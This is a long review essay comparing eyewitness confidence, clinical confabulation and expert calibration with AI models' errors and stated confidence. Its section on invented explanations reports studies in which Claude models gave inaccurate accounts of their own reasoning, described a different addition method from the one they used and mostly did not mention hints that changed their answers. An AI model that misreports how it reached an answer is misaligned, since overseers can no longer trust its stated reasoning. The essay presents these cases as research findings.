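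Researchers still disagree about whether good procedure is enough when the witness barely saw the culprit. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, high-confidence identifications were 89% accurate at 210 feet, but fewer than 3% of participants made a high-confidence suspect identification at that distance, compared with 33% at 10 feet. Wixted and Mickes infer that witnesses notice when their view was poor and require a stronger match before making a confident identification. Koriat and Goldsmith's participants similarly withheld more answers when mistakes carried a larger penalty.

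In another experiment, by Lockamyeir and colleagues, this adjustment was not enough. Participants who saw the culprit from 20 metres could hardly tell guilty from innocent suspects, and only 63% of their high-confidence identifications were correct. There were only 19 such identifications from 1,194 people, so Wixted and Mickes warn that a few careless participants could have distorted the result. Their warning is reasonable, but such a small sample also doesn't show that confidence remains reliable at that distance.

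Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, reject the idea that confident witnesses are highly accurate however well they saw the culprit. They showed 842 children and 213 adults a minor theft in virtual reality, with the culprits visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Memory was weak in every group. High confidence did not predict high accuracy among the children, and the adults made too few confident identifications to analyse. Moore and colleagues also list earlier studies in which adults' high-confidence identifications were less than 95% accurate, including those made by people who were poor at recognising faces and people who took a long time to decide.

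Part of the dispute is about how to measure accuracy. Giacona and colleagues reanalysed the Houston data and found that 87% of high-confidence picks landed on the suspect when the witness had had a good view, compared with 71% when the view was poor. They concluded that a poor view makes even confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes found nearly the same percentages in the laboratory data, 88% and 73%, but they could also check which suspects were guilty. Of the suspects whom participants confidently picked, 98% were guilty after a good view and 96% after a worse one. These guilt rates are more useful to a judge deciding how far to trust an identification of the defendant. The share of picks that landed on the suspect is the better measure of how well people recognise a face, because picking a filler is also a failure of recognition.

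### Feedback and repeated tests

A witness's confidence can also change after the choice. Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, showed 1,565 people a video of four football fans attacking a man, followed by one lineup for each attacker. After each answer, participants read a randomly chosen message, either "You did very well! This matches what most people answered" or one saying that most people had answered differently, and then reported their confidence.

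The feedback came too late to affect participants' choices, but it greatly affected their confidence. After negative feedback, participants picked 242 guilty and 35 innocent suspects with high confidence, so 87% of these identifications were right. After positive feedback, the numbers were 375 and 109, or 77%, with roughly three times as many confident identifications of innocent people as after negative feedback. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it does not show how far either figure is from what the same people would have produced without it.

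Feedback affected confidence most when participants had guessed. Bell and colleagues estimate that high confidence was 72% as common after negative feedback as after praise when participants had recognised the culprit, but only 24% as common when they had guessed. An officer who says "good, that's our man" therefore raises confidence most in witnesses who guessed.

Testing a witness again creates a similar problem. The suspect's face may look familiar at a second lineup or in court only because the witness saw it at the first lineup. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989 – 2020)*, which covers 375 people whom DNA evidence helped to clear, reports that 69% of the cases involved a mistaken identification. Of those cases, 77% involved more than one identification procedure, and 54% involved a mistaken identification in court. In 18%, a witness had failed to identify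 the innocent person at least once. Wixted and Mickes say it is hard to find DNA exonerations in which the witness was already highly confident at the first test. These findings fit the idea that confidence grew after the first test, but they do not prove that repeated testing caused the errors, because nobody has comparable figures for witnesses who identified the right person.

### What exonerations can and cannot measure

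The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 147 people exonerated in the United States in 2024. Mistaken witness identification contributed to 38 of their convictions, or 26%. Perjury or false accusation (72%) and official misconduct (71%) were much more common. A case can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

The 26% figure is the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a mistaken witness, not the rate at which witnesses make mistakes. The Registry can't be used to calculate that rate because it lacks the total number of identifications, including correct ones, and the number of undiscovered mistakes.

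The share also depends on which cases come to light. It is 69% in the Innocence Project's DNA cases, but 31% among the 130 people in that group who had been convicted of murder. Murder and manslaughter made up 58% of the Registry's 2024 cases, so the difference between 69% and 26% need not reflect any change in witnesses' memories. Totals also jump when investigators uncover one corrupt officer. In 2022 there were 105 drug exonerations, 99 of them in the county that includes Chicago. A year's total can also change after the year ends. Harold Levy's blog post *April 14* (2026), which quotes the Registry's next report, gives a revised count of 158 for 2024.

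*Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups* (Amendola, Mickes and colleagues, 2025) estimates a wrongful conviction rate of 0.03% by dividing about 58 violent-crime exonerations a year by about 184,000 violent felony convictions. This counts every undiscovered wrongful conviction as correct, so the figure is a minimum and can't support the paper's suggestion that the courts nearly always get it right. The other estimates the paper cites range from 0.016% to 6%, almost a 400-fold difference. Even an exact rate of wrongful conviction would not measure witnesses' accuracy, since many convictions involve no eyewitness and a witness who picks a filler rarely helps to convict anyone.

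### Which witness to use as a standard

An AI system required to be "as reliable as an eyewitness" could face a target of 54% or 98% based on the same laboratory participants. A test comparable to a well-run lineup would let the system answer "none of these", allow it only one attempt, and record its confidence before anyone reacts to its answer. If the human score excludes filler picks because the police can recognise them as mistakes, the system's score should exclude errors that its users could recognise as easily.

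Anyone using eyewitness accuracy as a reference standard would also have to choose between results under good procedure and results under the procedures police actually use. Several official bodies, including the US Department of Justice, have recommended that police record a witness's initial confidence. Indiana adopted its first statewide rules on eyewitness identification only in 2025, according to the Innocence Project's *The Breakthrough Policy Wins We Secured That Shaped 2025*. Police there must now warn witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup and choose fillers who fit the description of the culprit. Amendola and colleagues report that 64% of US police agencies still use showups, in which the witness sees only the suspect, usually soon after the crime. Because a showup has no fillers, every mistaken identification is of the suspect. Wixted and Mickes estimate that high-confidence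 identifications are about 80% accurate in a highly suggestive showup, compared with about 95% in a well-run lineup.

Police files can't be used to establish how accurate the typical witness is either. In a 2013 survey that Steblay and Wells cite, 37% of agencies said they wrote no report when a witness did not pick the suspect. Many filler picks therefore go unrecorded, so a human baseline drawn from police files would overstate witnesses' accuracy.

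## Confabulation in patients and in healthy people

Some people with brain damage are wrong about where they are, what they did yesterday and how old their children are, although nobody has misled them. A mistaken witness, by contrast, is usually wrong about one part of something that really happened. Neurologists call the patients' disorder confabulation, and the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in 1891. Many AI researchers now use the same word for language models' false statements. Whether the word fits depends on what goes wrong in these patients, which neurologists still dispute.

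### The clinical picture

Korsakoff syndrome is a severe loss of memory, typically in malnourished people who drink heavily. *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients* (Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2008) reports interviews with 42 patients, who confabulated more than healthy people, most of all about their own lives. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a 67-year-old woman with the syndrome. When a doctor asked how her illness had begun, she said that a sore throat had kept her home from school and her mother had called the doctor.

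Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes, can have similar effects. The usual causes are a burst aneurysm, a head injury or inflammation of the brain. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman who had a brain haemorrhage from an aneurysm. She did not believe she was in a hospital, and vividly explained how she had arranged her several rooms there. She walked out of a test session to watch her children, who she thought were playing on the terrace. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not eaten. Her children were all adults, and she got upset whenever someone told her so. After four months she had not improved, and the hospital moved her to a closed unit.

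Most confabulations sound more ordinary. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that less than 5% of the confabulations in their group's research were bizarre or implausible. One of their patients, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a sick friend and that a neurologist had then noticed he had problems too. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. People can rarely recognise a confabulation, or a chatbot's plausible error, unless they already know the facts.

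### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1972 the psychiatrist Berlyne distinguished "momentary" confabulations, which draw on real memories and usually answer a question, from "fantastic" ones. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, this led Kopelman to introduce the terms most researchers use today. Provoked confabulations are responses to a question or a memory test, and spontaneous confabulations occur without prompting.

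Schnider and colleagues tested whether spontaneous confabulation is a more severe version of the provoked kind. They studied 16 patients with severe amnesia and counted six as spontaneous confabulators because they had acted on a false belief at least once. They measured provoked confabulation by having patients learn a list of words and counting the words they recalled that weren't on it. Healthy people produce about one. The woman with the suitcase produced none, while another woman, who never confabulated in conversation, produced 37. Spontaneous and provoked confabulation therefore look like separate disorders.

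Patients who correctly recalled more of the list also tended to produce more false words. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients searched their damaged memory more widely and so found more words, both right and wrong.

Schnider and colleagues also tested the usual assumption that people confabulate to fill gaps in memory. They asked 15 questions about people, places and things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Nine of the 15 patients tested answered none of them, so they did not fill every gap. The spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 on average, compared with 0.8 for healthy people. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only five spontaneous confabulators, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The review *Confabulations (II)* calls the gap-filling explanation outdated. Schnider (2013) is more cautious in *Orbitofrontal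 Reality Filtering*, accepting that gap-filling explains some false answers to questions but not why patients act on false beliefs.

### Rival accounts of the cause

Schnider argues that spontaneous confabulators cannot filter out memories that have nothing to do with the present. By his account, when a memory comes to a healthy person's mind, the orbitofrontal cortex signals if it does not relate to the present, before the person recognises what the memory is about. Without that signal, an old memory of feeding a small boy feels like something to do this morning. Recordings of healthy people's brain activity put the filtering at 200 to 300 milliseconds and recognition at 400 to 600, so the filtering would happen too early for conscious reasoning.

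His main evidence is a picture test. Participants see a long series of pictures and say whether each one has already appeared in the series. Later they repeat the test with the same pictures, so every picture looks familiar and they must sense whether they saw it in this round or only in the previous one. In the 1996 study, every spontaneous confabulator who took the test had a larger increase in false alarms than any patient who did not spontaneously confabulate. In later work, patients whose test performance recovered also stopped confabulating.

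Moscovitch (1995) argues in *Confabulation* that patients confabulate when their search for a memory goes wrong and they do not check the result. Some cues bring back a memory automatically. Without such a cue, a person has to work out where to look, find something that triggers a memory, check the result against what else they know, and start again if it does not fit.

Moscovitch's patient HW, aged 61, said that he had been married for four months, though he had been married to the same woman for over 30 years. When the interviewer asked about his four grown-up children, HW laughed, replied "Not bad for 4 months!" and said that he and his wife had adopted them. Moscovitch calls the four-month claim a primary confabulation and the adoption story a secondary one, invented to reconcile the first with the facts. He adds that when such patients fail to answer a question correctly, they most often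 give no answer.

Dalla Barba and La Corte think these patients have a distorted sense of personal time. In their theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain essential for memory, places events in a person's own past, present or future. If it receives distorted information, the patient mistakes a habit for a single event. For example, a retired man says he went to work yesterday. Their group showed people some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients judged that the repeated items had appeared only once, a mistake other amnesic patients did not make.

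The theories differ on which brain damage should prevent confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte predict that nobody whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides will confabulate, and cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had damage there. Schnider replies that such damage does not prevent confabulation. One of his examples is a young lawyer with brain inflammation who searched for her files because she thought she was due in court. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that the inflammation in her right hippocampus was only mild, so her case does not disprove their prediction.

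Evidence about general knowledge is also mixed. If confabulation were only a disorder of personal time, patients should not confabulate about history or geography. Many answer such questions correctly, but Moscovitch describes others who confabulate about them. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes another such patient, although she also had cancer, which may have made her confabulation worse.

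Schnider's spontaneous confabulators scored about the same as other amnesic patients on standard tests of planning and self-control, which is evidence against a general failure of the frontal lobes. Moscovitch points out that these tests mostly detect damage to the sides of the frontal lobes and could miss the damage relevant to confabulation. Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues found that some confabulating patients failed both Schnider's picture test and a test of telling very similar items apart. Schnider found that the two tasks produce different brain signals, but accepts that both problems may contribute to confabulation in some patients.

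The theories probably explain different patients. Schnider's picture test best predicts which patients will act on a false belief. But he concedes that only a small proportion of patients who give false answers in conversation have the filtering problem, and that most people with a typical orbitofrontal injury never develop lasting confusion about reality. Moscovitch's theory more naturally explains false answers to questions, which are also the closest clinical counterpart to a chatbot's errors.

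### Invented explanations

HW explained a fact about his own life by inventing a plausible reason. People without memory disorders do this too when they explain their choices. Early evidence came from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a picture of a chicken claw and a picture of a snowy scene at the same time. The claw reached only his left hemisphere, which controls speech, and the snowy scene reached only his right. He then picked out related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had probably chosen the shovel because of the snow, but the picture of the snow had not reached the hemisphere that produced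 his explanation.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people often do much the same. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who guessed why someone had acted often gave the same reasons as the person who had acted. They concluded that people usually infer their reasons from common beliefs about behaviour instead of observing them directly. Ben Newell and David Shanks later objected that position may have affected the choices indirectly. If shoppers went from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse, they could truthfully say they had judged quality.

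Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by creating cases in which the stated reason could not be the real one. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but on three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed about 13% of the switches immediately, and at most 26% counting those who later said they had suspected something. One participant said he had chosen a woman because he liked earrings, although the woman he had really chosen wore none. In a later supermarket experiment, shoppers tasted jam or smelled tea and detected no more than a third of the switches.

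The researchers named this effect choice blindness. It shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not how many everyday explanations are invented, because people rarely have to defend a choice that someone has secretly swapped.

Language models also misdescribe how they reached an answer, and in their case researchers can inspect the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it gave the explanation that most people would expect. In another study that year, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed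 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time.

A further experiment by Lindsey in 2025 resembles choice blindness. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the internal pattern for "bread" in the model's earlier processing, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model's account of itself therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and was not pure invention, although that state could be planted and the reason the model gave was false.

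### How far the analogy with AI holds

A model's error is like a gap-filling confabulation only if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. To test for this, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions. When an answer was wrong, they reworded the question, varied the instructions and changed the settings that control how the model picks words. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a human mistake in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often say "two", though they know that it was Noah's ark. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a confabulation. In the remaining errors, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least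 once.

| Type of error | Share of errors when all instructions asked for an answer | Share when one instruction also allowed "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

By this test, most of these errors were therefore not gaps in knowledge. But on a typical question in the semantic-illusion group, the models were right for only 13% to 17% of the rewordings, so some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses. Nearly all the confabulations disappeared once the models were allowed to say that they did not know. The models might still have answered the original question, because admitting uncertainty under any one version was enough to change the label. Still, the result suggests that much of the gap-filling depended on the instructions, as well as on training that rewards guessing, whereas the woman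 with the suitcase confabulated without any instruction or question.

Like provoked confabulators, models give fluent, plausible answers without needing any intent to deceive. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, compared false answers from a person and a model. The person, who had no expert knowledge, answered 212 questions on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming from memory, writing whatever came to mind. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, for example, this person might say that it corrects misfolded proteins. Marín also had a Claude model write plausible false answers to the same questions. He then tested whether software that measures similarity of meaning would rate the correct answer as closer to the question than the false one. Four versions of the software did so for 69% to 78% of the person's false answers and 73% to 76% of the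 model's, where guessing would give 50%.

The person's and the model's false answers were about equally hard to detect, but this is little evidence that they had similar causes. Neither was confabulating in the clinical sense, because the person knew they were guessing and the model was following an instruction to write something false. One person's guesses also cannot represent those of people in general.

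Some AI agents also act on false accounts they produced themselves. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied agents that write a note about each failed attempt at a task and read it before trying again. They examined 16 simulated household tasks in which an agent running on GPT-3.5, an old model, kept writing nearly the same note. None of its 121 notes named the right object. In one task the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, and all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the task at every attempt. Deleting the notes let the agent solve two of the 16 tasks on the first try. The agent behaved much like a patient who keeps packing her suitcase. But GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object every time and still solved only two of the tasks, so false notes were not the main reason for failure.

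Familiarity may mislead models in roughly the way it misleads patients on Schnider's picture test. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, but that recognising a name suppresses this default. The model can then answer even if it knows little beyond the name, as when it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write.

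The analogy between patients and models fails in several respects. Patients confabulate mostly about their own lives, drawing on real experiences and habits, and many can still say who the president is. A chatbot has no past life to confuse with the present, and its typical errors concern obscure facts about the world. Patients also confabulate because injury or illness has damaged a system that used to work. A model can produce falsehoods while working as its training shaped it, so engineers have no healthy state to restore. Patients usually cannot be talked out of the disorder, whereas changing the instructions removed most of the confabulations in Kim's experiment.

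### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

These differences are part of a dispute over what to call AI errors. Critics of "hallucination" object that it suggests a faulty perception, when a chatbot answering from its training perceives nothing. "Confabulation" avoids that problem but implies a particular cause. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both words and prefer "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt defined as speech without regard for whether it is true. Like Marcus, they hold that a chatbot produces true and false sentences in the same way, and they conclude that a special word for the false ones misleads people about how it works. In *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), Shao separates AI errors from human misinformation on the grounds that models have no beliefs or communicative goals and lack the awareness to recognise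 their own errors.

Evidence from inside models counts against the strongest form of these claims. If recognising a name changes whether Claude answers, and permission to say "I don't know" changes Llama's output, then models process some information about their own knowledge, however unreliably. "Indifferent to truth" is too simple a description of these models, though it may fit a model without such a mechanism.

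Researchers disagree about what "confabulation" means when applied to AI. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists through every rewording, Marín for an answer that strays from the subject matter of a correct one, and Dixit and colleagues for a false note that an agent stores and reuses. The philosophical paper *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can even be true by accident. If so, counting errors would miss some confabulations. "Hallucination" is no better defined. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of the papers they audited restricted it to confident or plausible errors. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own papers had done so.

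"Hallucination" is the safer general term if it means only that a model has presented a falsehood as fact, because that definition does not imply a cause. "Confabulation" is useful when there is evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

### Why patients cannot supply a human baseline

Studies of confabulation explain how a sincere person can say false things, but they do not show how often people do so. Neurologists select patients for their symptoms and ask questions that tend to bring out confabulations. Six of the 16 patients in the 1996 study confabulated spontaneously, but all 16 had severe amnesia and were in the same rehabilitation unit. That proportion does not measure how common confabulation is in the general population, or even among people with brain injuries.

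Even an exact error rate for confabulating patients would be a poor standard for AI. Nobody would rely on HW for a family history, or on the woman with the suitcase to decide when a child needs feeding. A model could make fewer errors than these patients and still be far too unreliable for any job that people normally give to someone with a healthy memory.

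## Tests of whether experts and AI models know when they are wrong

Confabulating patients cannot tell that their stories are false. Healthy people usually have some idea of how likely they are to be right, and AI models will also output an estimate, as a percentage, when asked. A low estimate makes a wrong answer less harmful because the reader knows to check it. Psychologists have long tested whether people's estimates can be trusted, and AI researchers now run the same tests on models.

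### Scoring confidence

Suppose someone answers 100 questions, says "90% sure" every time and gets 75 right. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 15 points, so they are overconfident by 15 points. If confidence varies between answers, researchers sort the answers into bins, such as all those given at 80% to 90%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

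$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The example has only one bin, so its ECE is 0.15. The measure does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and it depends on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries.

The Brier score needs no bins. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If $p_i$ is the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

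$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. In the example, each right answer contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the score is 0.21. Someone with the same answers who said "75% sure" every time would score 0.1875. Stating one's true level of confidence always gives the best expected score.

Good calibration does not by itself show that someone can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers measure that ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

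### Overconfidence in people

Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed the early human studies in 1982. Participants mostly answered general-knowledge questions and were usually overconfident. When people were certain how to spell a difficult word, they were right about 80% of the time. People who judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia were 68% confident on average and 53% right. In another study, business students gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained a particular figure, such as annual egg production in the United States. The true figure fell outside the range 43% of the time, rather than the 2% implied by their confidence.

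Experts can be just as overconfident. In 1999 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on specialists who had predicted political events around the world. Outcomes they considered at least 80% likely happened 45% of the time. In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American physicians to diagnose written cases. The physicians got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. This shows that they barely noticed how much worse they were doing, though it doesn't give an exact calibration error, because a rating of 6.4 is not strictly a claim to be right 64% of the time. The more confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests.

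Dentists and dental students showed a similar pattern in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. They got 70% of diagnoses right on the easiest of seven cases and 35% on the hardest, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a study of hospital doctors in training, differences in average confidence explained only 3% of the differences in accuracy. The trainees wanted to look something up in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

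Clinicians' confidence can partly indicate whether they are right. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* tested clinicians on images of facial skin lesions. When they only had to tell melanoma from harmless lesions, they were right 71% of the time overall and 78% when they felt at least mildly confident, so more than a fifth of their confident diagnoses were still wrong.

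### Feedback

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. The 1982 review included almost 25,000 rain forecasts made in Chicago over four years in the 1970s, and the stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained.

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition in general, agreed that it deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities through practice with prompt, clear feedback. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can soon check hundreds of forecasts. A doctor may never learn that a patient later got a different diagnosis elsewhere, and a political specialist may wait years for an outcome and then argue about whether the prediction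 came true. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, because people can feel sure of an intuition that has no sound basis.

Feedback probably doesn't fully explain why weather forecasters are well calibrated, since they also answer the same question every day and can consult statistical models. But other evidence suggests that calibration is partly a skill. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training can improve both people's calibration and their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A human baseline for calibration therefore depends on the profession and on whether people have received feedback on their accuracy.

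### Whether the questions create the overconfidence

In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that psychologists had produced much of the overconfidence by choosing misleading questions. People often answer from a rule of thumb, such as that a city with a famous football team is probably large. The rule works for most cities, but a quiz-writer tends to pick the exceptions. The researchers tested German students, who were 67% confident and 53% right on a typical set of general-knowledge questions. When the questions asked which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger, the students were 71% confident and 72% right.

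The criticism is partly right. Choosing questions at random removes trick questions, but it doesn't remove difficult ones. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and still found substantial overconfidence when they asked which state ranked higher on something people knew little about, such as the high-school graduation rate.

People tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and can be underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern without assuming vanity or wishful thinking. If confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does when the questions get harder. Someone whose confidence stays near 75% will look overconfident on a test where they get half the answers right, and underconfident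 on one where they get 90% right. A calibration figure for people or models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. Meyer's study shows how little doctors' confidence responded to difficulty, but because its harder cases were hard by design, it doesn't show how overconfident doctors are with their usual patients.

### People and chatbots on the same tests

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran five experiments in which people and chatbots did the same tasks and rated their confidence. The tasks were predicting American football results and Oscar winners, recognising quick sketches, and answering two sets of trivia questions, one about a university whose data were not online. The chatbots were versions available free between late 2023 and early 2025, so the results are out of date for AI, but this is still the most thorough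 direct comparison.

In each experiment, people and chatbots estimated how many answers they had got right, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the actual number. In 24 comparisons, the chatbots' estimates were closer than people's 13 times, about as close four times and further off seven times. On the football task, people's estimates were off by 15.7 percentage points on average and ChatGPT's by 9.4, but some of the human error was due to chance. With about 15 games a week, even a perfectly calibrated person who gets 60% right would be off by about 10 points through chance alone.

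The sketches produced the largest differences. Participants predicted their score out of 20 before the main round and estimated it again afterwards, without being told which answers were right.

| | Sketches recognised | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates improved once they had done the task, while both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini failed almost every sketch and then estimated that it had got most of them right. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use the experience of struggling with a question as a clue, which chatbots lack. But Claude Haiku's estimates improved with experience in both experiments that included it.

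People's and chatbots' ability to tell which of their answers were wrong depended on the task. Both did fairly well on the sketches, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.79. On the first set of trivia questions, people's AUROC was 0.50, so their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, while Claude Sonnet's was 0.65. On the questions about the university, everyone scored between 0.52 and 0.58. Experts may do better in their own field. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports that both neuroscientists and models were right more often when they were more confident. It calls both "calibrated" for this reason, but a positive relationship between confidence and accuracy is a weaker finding than a match between stated percentages and results.

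Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, reached a less favourable conclusion about models of the same period. They used yes-or-no reasoning questions generated by an algorithm, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. People were 70% confident and right 66% of the time. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. When people said they were certain, they were right only 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. When they said they were guessing, they were right 54% of the time. As stated confidence fell, the models became more overconfident and people became less so. Sun and colleagues expected the problem to persist even if models became more knowledgeable.

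### Newer models

Newer results only partly support that pessimism. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% right. Like people, they were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science questions.

One of the six sets controls difficulty exactly. The model reads a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the true probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 81% and 92%. Most of the error came from simpler chat models, which were 67% confident when the true probability averaged 53%. Five "reasoning" models, which work through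 a problem before answering, averaged 54% on both measures.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the models scored worse than the 0.1875 that one would expect from guessing at random and always saying "25% sure". The worst score, 0.367, belonged to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model released around the same time as the best ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so it is no longer true that models are always overconfident.

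A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models. The volunteer did this despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. If each had given their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208, so the volunteer gained much more from knowing which answers to doubt. But this was one person, and nobody knows how typical that person is.

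The largest recent failure comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that combines geometry with differential equations. They asked for only conjectures the model had at least a 50% chance of settling, with the chance stated for each. They set aside 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's stated chances averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying "50%" every time.

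The model settled nine of 87 open conjectures. It solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, so a mathematician could use them to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict which attempts would succeed.

Gigerenzer's criticism of psychologists' quizzes applies here too. A list limited to problems that a model rates at 50% or more will tend to include those it has badly overrated and leave out those it has badly underrated, so some of the 51-point gap probably comes from how the list was made. The model was also predicting whether it would succeed at work it had not started, which is different from judging an answer it has already given. No mathematician made forecasts for the same list, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better. Khaitan and colleagues remark that mathematicians also misjudge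 which problems they can solve, and sometimes spend years on one they have misjudged.

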